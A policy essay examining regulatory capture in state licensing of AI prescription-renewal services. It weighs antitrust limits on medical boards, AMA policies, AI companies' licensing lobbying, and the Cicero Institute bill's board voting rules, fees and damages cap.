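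Suppose a medical board made up mostly of doctors sent similar letters to companies that renew prescriptions with AI, in a state whose practice act doesn't mention software. The companies could sue, as Teladoc did in Texas. The board would face much less antitrust risk if it instead asked a court for an injunction, as Pennsylvania's medical board did against Character Technologies, because a judge would then decide. Utah's medical board took little antitrust risk when it called for the suspension of Doctronic's pilot, since it could only advise.

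*Dental Examiners* doesn't stop a profession from lobbying. Antitrust law generally protects people who ask a legislature for a law, even if their aim is to hurt a competitor. A medical association that can't get its board to exclude AI can still ask the legislature to do it, as South Carolina's optometrists did with online eye tests.

### Are doctors trying to keep AI out?

Doctors have an obvious interest in the AMA's policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician, but they could still be right. They see patients harmed by bad advice, and they know what a routine prescription renewal can miss. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for some of their objections. Many doctors handle renewal requests without pay and might be glad to give them up, although a renewal can also lead to a paid visit.

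Asking whether any evidence could change a licensing rule is more useful than asking what motivated it. A rule that AI may only assist, whatever its results, fails this test, while a requirement that an AI service match doctors on real patients passes because a good service can meet it.

The AMA's June policy allows AI only to assist, so no evidence could qualify an autonomous service. But its October framework accepts a kind of license for AI. Nonalgorithmic cites a footnote that defines this as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role, as distinct from a license to practice medicine. The framework is good evidence against the charge that the AMA simply wants to exclude competitors, though the charge is more convincing against the June policy.

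### Are AI companies trying to keep rivals out?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. OpenAI was then the best-known AI company, and critics quickly accused him of trying to protect its lead. A startup might not be able to afford a license. Groups that publish open models, which anyone can download and run, might not be able to meet its conditions at all, because they can't switch off copies the way a company can switch off a model on its own servers.

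Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said later that year that large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to get rules that would damage open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation. Meta also had an interest in the outcome, because it was giving away its own models at the time.

Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open models, and in 2023 only a few rich companies could reach the capability threshold in his proposal. For the first few years, this is a good reply to the objection that licensing protects incumbents. It gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper, because a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies too, and if regulators keep raising the threshold, large companies can lobby over each increase.

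Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models in September 2023, but Congress never passed one. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A simple explanation for the reversal is that companies support regulation when it seems likely to help them and oppose it when it seems likely to slow them down. The reversal doesn't fit the idea that OpenAI had a steady plan to shut out rivals through licensing.

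Clinical licensing raises the same worry because many compliance costs don't depend on how many patients a company has. Suppose every AI renewal service had to spend $1 million a year on compliance: $450,000 on supervised tests of monthly updates, $250,000 on a medical director, and $300,000 on audits, reports and lawyers. Suppose also that each patient paid $60 a year, about the price of Utah's acne app.

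| | 10,000 patients | 10 million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost per patient | $100 | 10 cents |
| Share of the $60 price | 167% | 0.2% |

The small company would lose $40 on every patient before paying for anything else. The large company would hardly notice the cost, and might gain if the requirement drove away a few rivals. It could therefore sincerely support very demanding rules and still profit from them.

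The Cicero Institute's bill could also favor closed models over open ones, probably by accident. It requires companies to keep complete copies of old versions of an open model, but exempts closed models they rent. Although the copies are cheap to store, they could help investigators prove a case against the company. The bill therefore gives companies a reason to choose a model that the state can't inspect. Open models would suit a licensing system in one respect, because a clinic can keep running the exact version that passed the test.

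### Who is lobbying in the states

Tanner reported that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. This gives every interested group many chances to influence the rules.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. He also runs a venture capital firm that invests in health care and technology. Earlier versions of the institute's bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute posted version 2.1 in September. In a short brief for legislators, the institute calls the bill an "Anti-California" strategy and predicts that companies will move to states that pass it. A state that hopes for the jobs they would bring has a reason to go easy on them, so capture could begin with the governor's economic plans rather than with the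 licensing agency.

Medical and therapists' groups are also lobbying. The AMA has asked legislatures to protect doctors from liability for AI errors, and therapists' associations sponsored California's vetoed bill on AI therapy. Technology companies have sometimes preferred delay. Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) reported that Colorado postponed a broad AI transparency law after heavy lobbying by the industry. Nonalgorithmic, citing the health news site STAT, expects more lobbying in 2027 because lobbyists are already organizing campaigns across several states.

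### Would the proposed cures work?

The Cicero bill has safeguards against capture by doctors. Six of the nine board members must approve any general rule the agency director proposes that materially restricts what AI services may do or makes it harder to enter the market. The director must also show substantial evidence of a danger to patients and choose the least restrictive way to deal with it.

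The two-thirds requirement is meant to keep the board's four clinicians from passing such a rule by themselves. But it also lets any four members block one, and four seats go to people from fields such as AI and health technology. If several companies' services started missing signs of bleeding, and the director wanted to require a doctor's review before any service renewed blood thinners, four members with ties to the industry could block the change. The director could still suspend a particular company without a vote, so the state could act in an emergency.

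An underrated advantage of the two-thirds rule is that it also covers barriers to entry, which would make it harder for large AI companies to get rules that keep out small ones. Its main fault is that the director can loosen a restriction without the board's approval but needs six votes and strong evidence to tighten one. A fairer rule would let a simple majority impose a restriction for a year, after which it would expire unless the evidence supported it. The state could then act on an early warning without giving doctors permanent protection from competition.

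Adding technologists to a board makes sense, since doctors may not understand why a model failed. But an engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, just as a doctor who competes with the company does. The bill sets no conflict-of-interest rule for board members, although a state's general ethics law might. The board has only one public member, and the governor can remove anyone at any time, which weakens the staggered terms that the bill describes as a protection against capture. A state could bar people with a financial stake in AI services from the board, give the public three seats instead of one, and require a reason for removal.

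The 90-day limit on licensing decisions is a good idea, especially for small companies, which may run out of money during a delay that a large company could afford. But if the agency misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license, so patients bear the risk of the agency being understaffed. The state could instead refund the application fee and let the company ask a judge to order a decision. If the state kept the automatic license, it could require a doctor to approve every case until the agency finished its review.

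Nonalgorithmic argues that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies, despite what the bill says about protecting the public from professional interests. The insurance provisions forbid insurers to refuse coverage for a service solely because a licensed AI company provided it. The institute could reply that any law permitting a useful service will help the people who sell it. That is a reasonable defense of the insurance provisions, since patients also benefit from coverage, but a poor defense of the damages cap, which helps companies by leaving injured patients with less money.

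The Cicero bill also prevents other licensing boards from restricting the use of licensed AI services. This would stop a medical board from punishing doctors merely for relying on a competitor's software. But if AI companies captured the new agency, the other boards would be less able to check it.

Scaling state fees to a company's size would help small companies only slightly. In the example above, the company spends nearly all of the $1 million on tests, staff and lawyers, so a lower fee would barely reduce the total.

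A state could go further by paying for the required work itself and charging every company per patient. The two companies' combined $2 million would come to about 20 cents for each of their 10.01 million patients. The small company would pay about $2,000 and the large one about $2 million. The large company could fairly complain that it was paying for a rival's tests, and weak companies might apply because the testing was nearly free. An upfront deposit, refunded to companies that passed the first exam, would discourage weak applicants.

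The state could also require less evidence from a company that agreed to strictly limit how many patients it takes, since its mistakes would reach fewer people. It might require 3,000 supervised cases from such a company and 30,000 from a large one. The smaller company's patients would be relying on weaker evidence, though, and the company should have to tell them that before they sign up.
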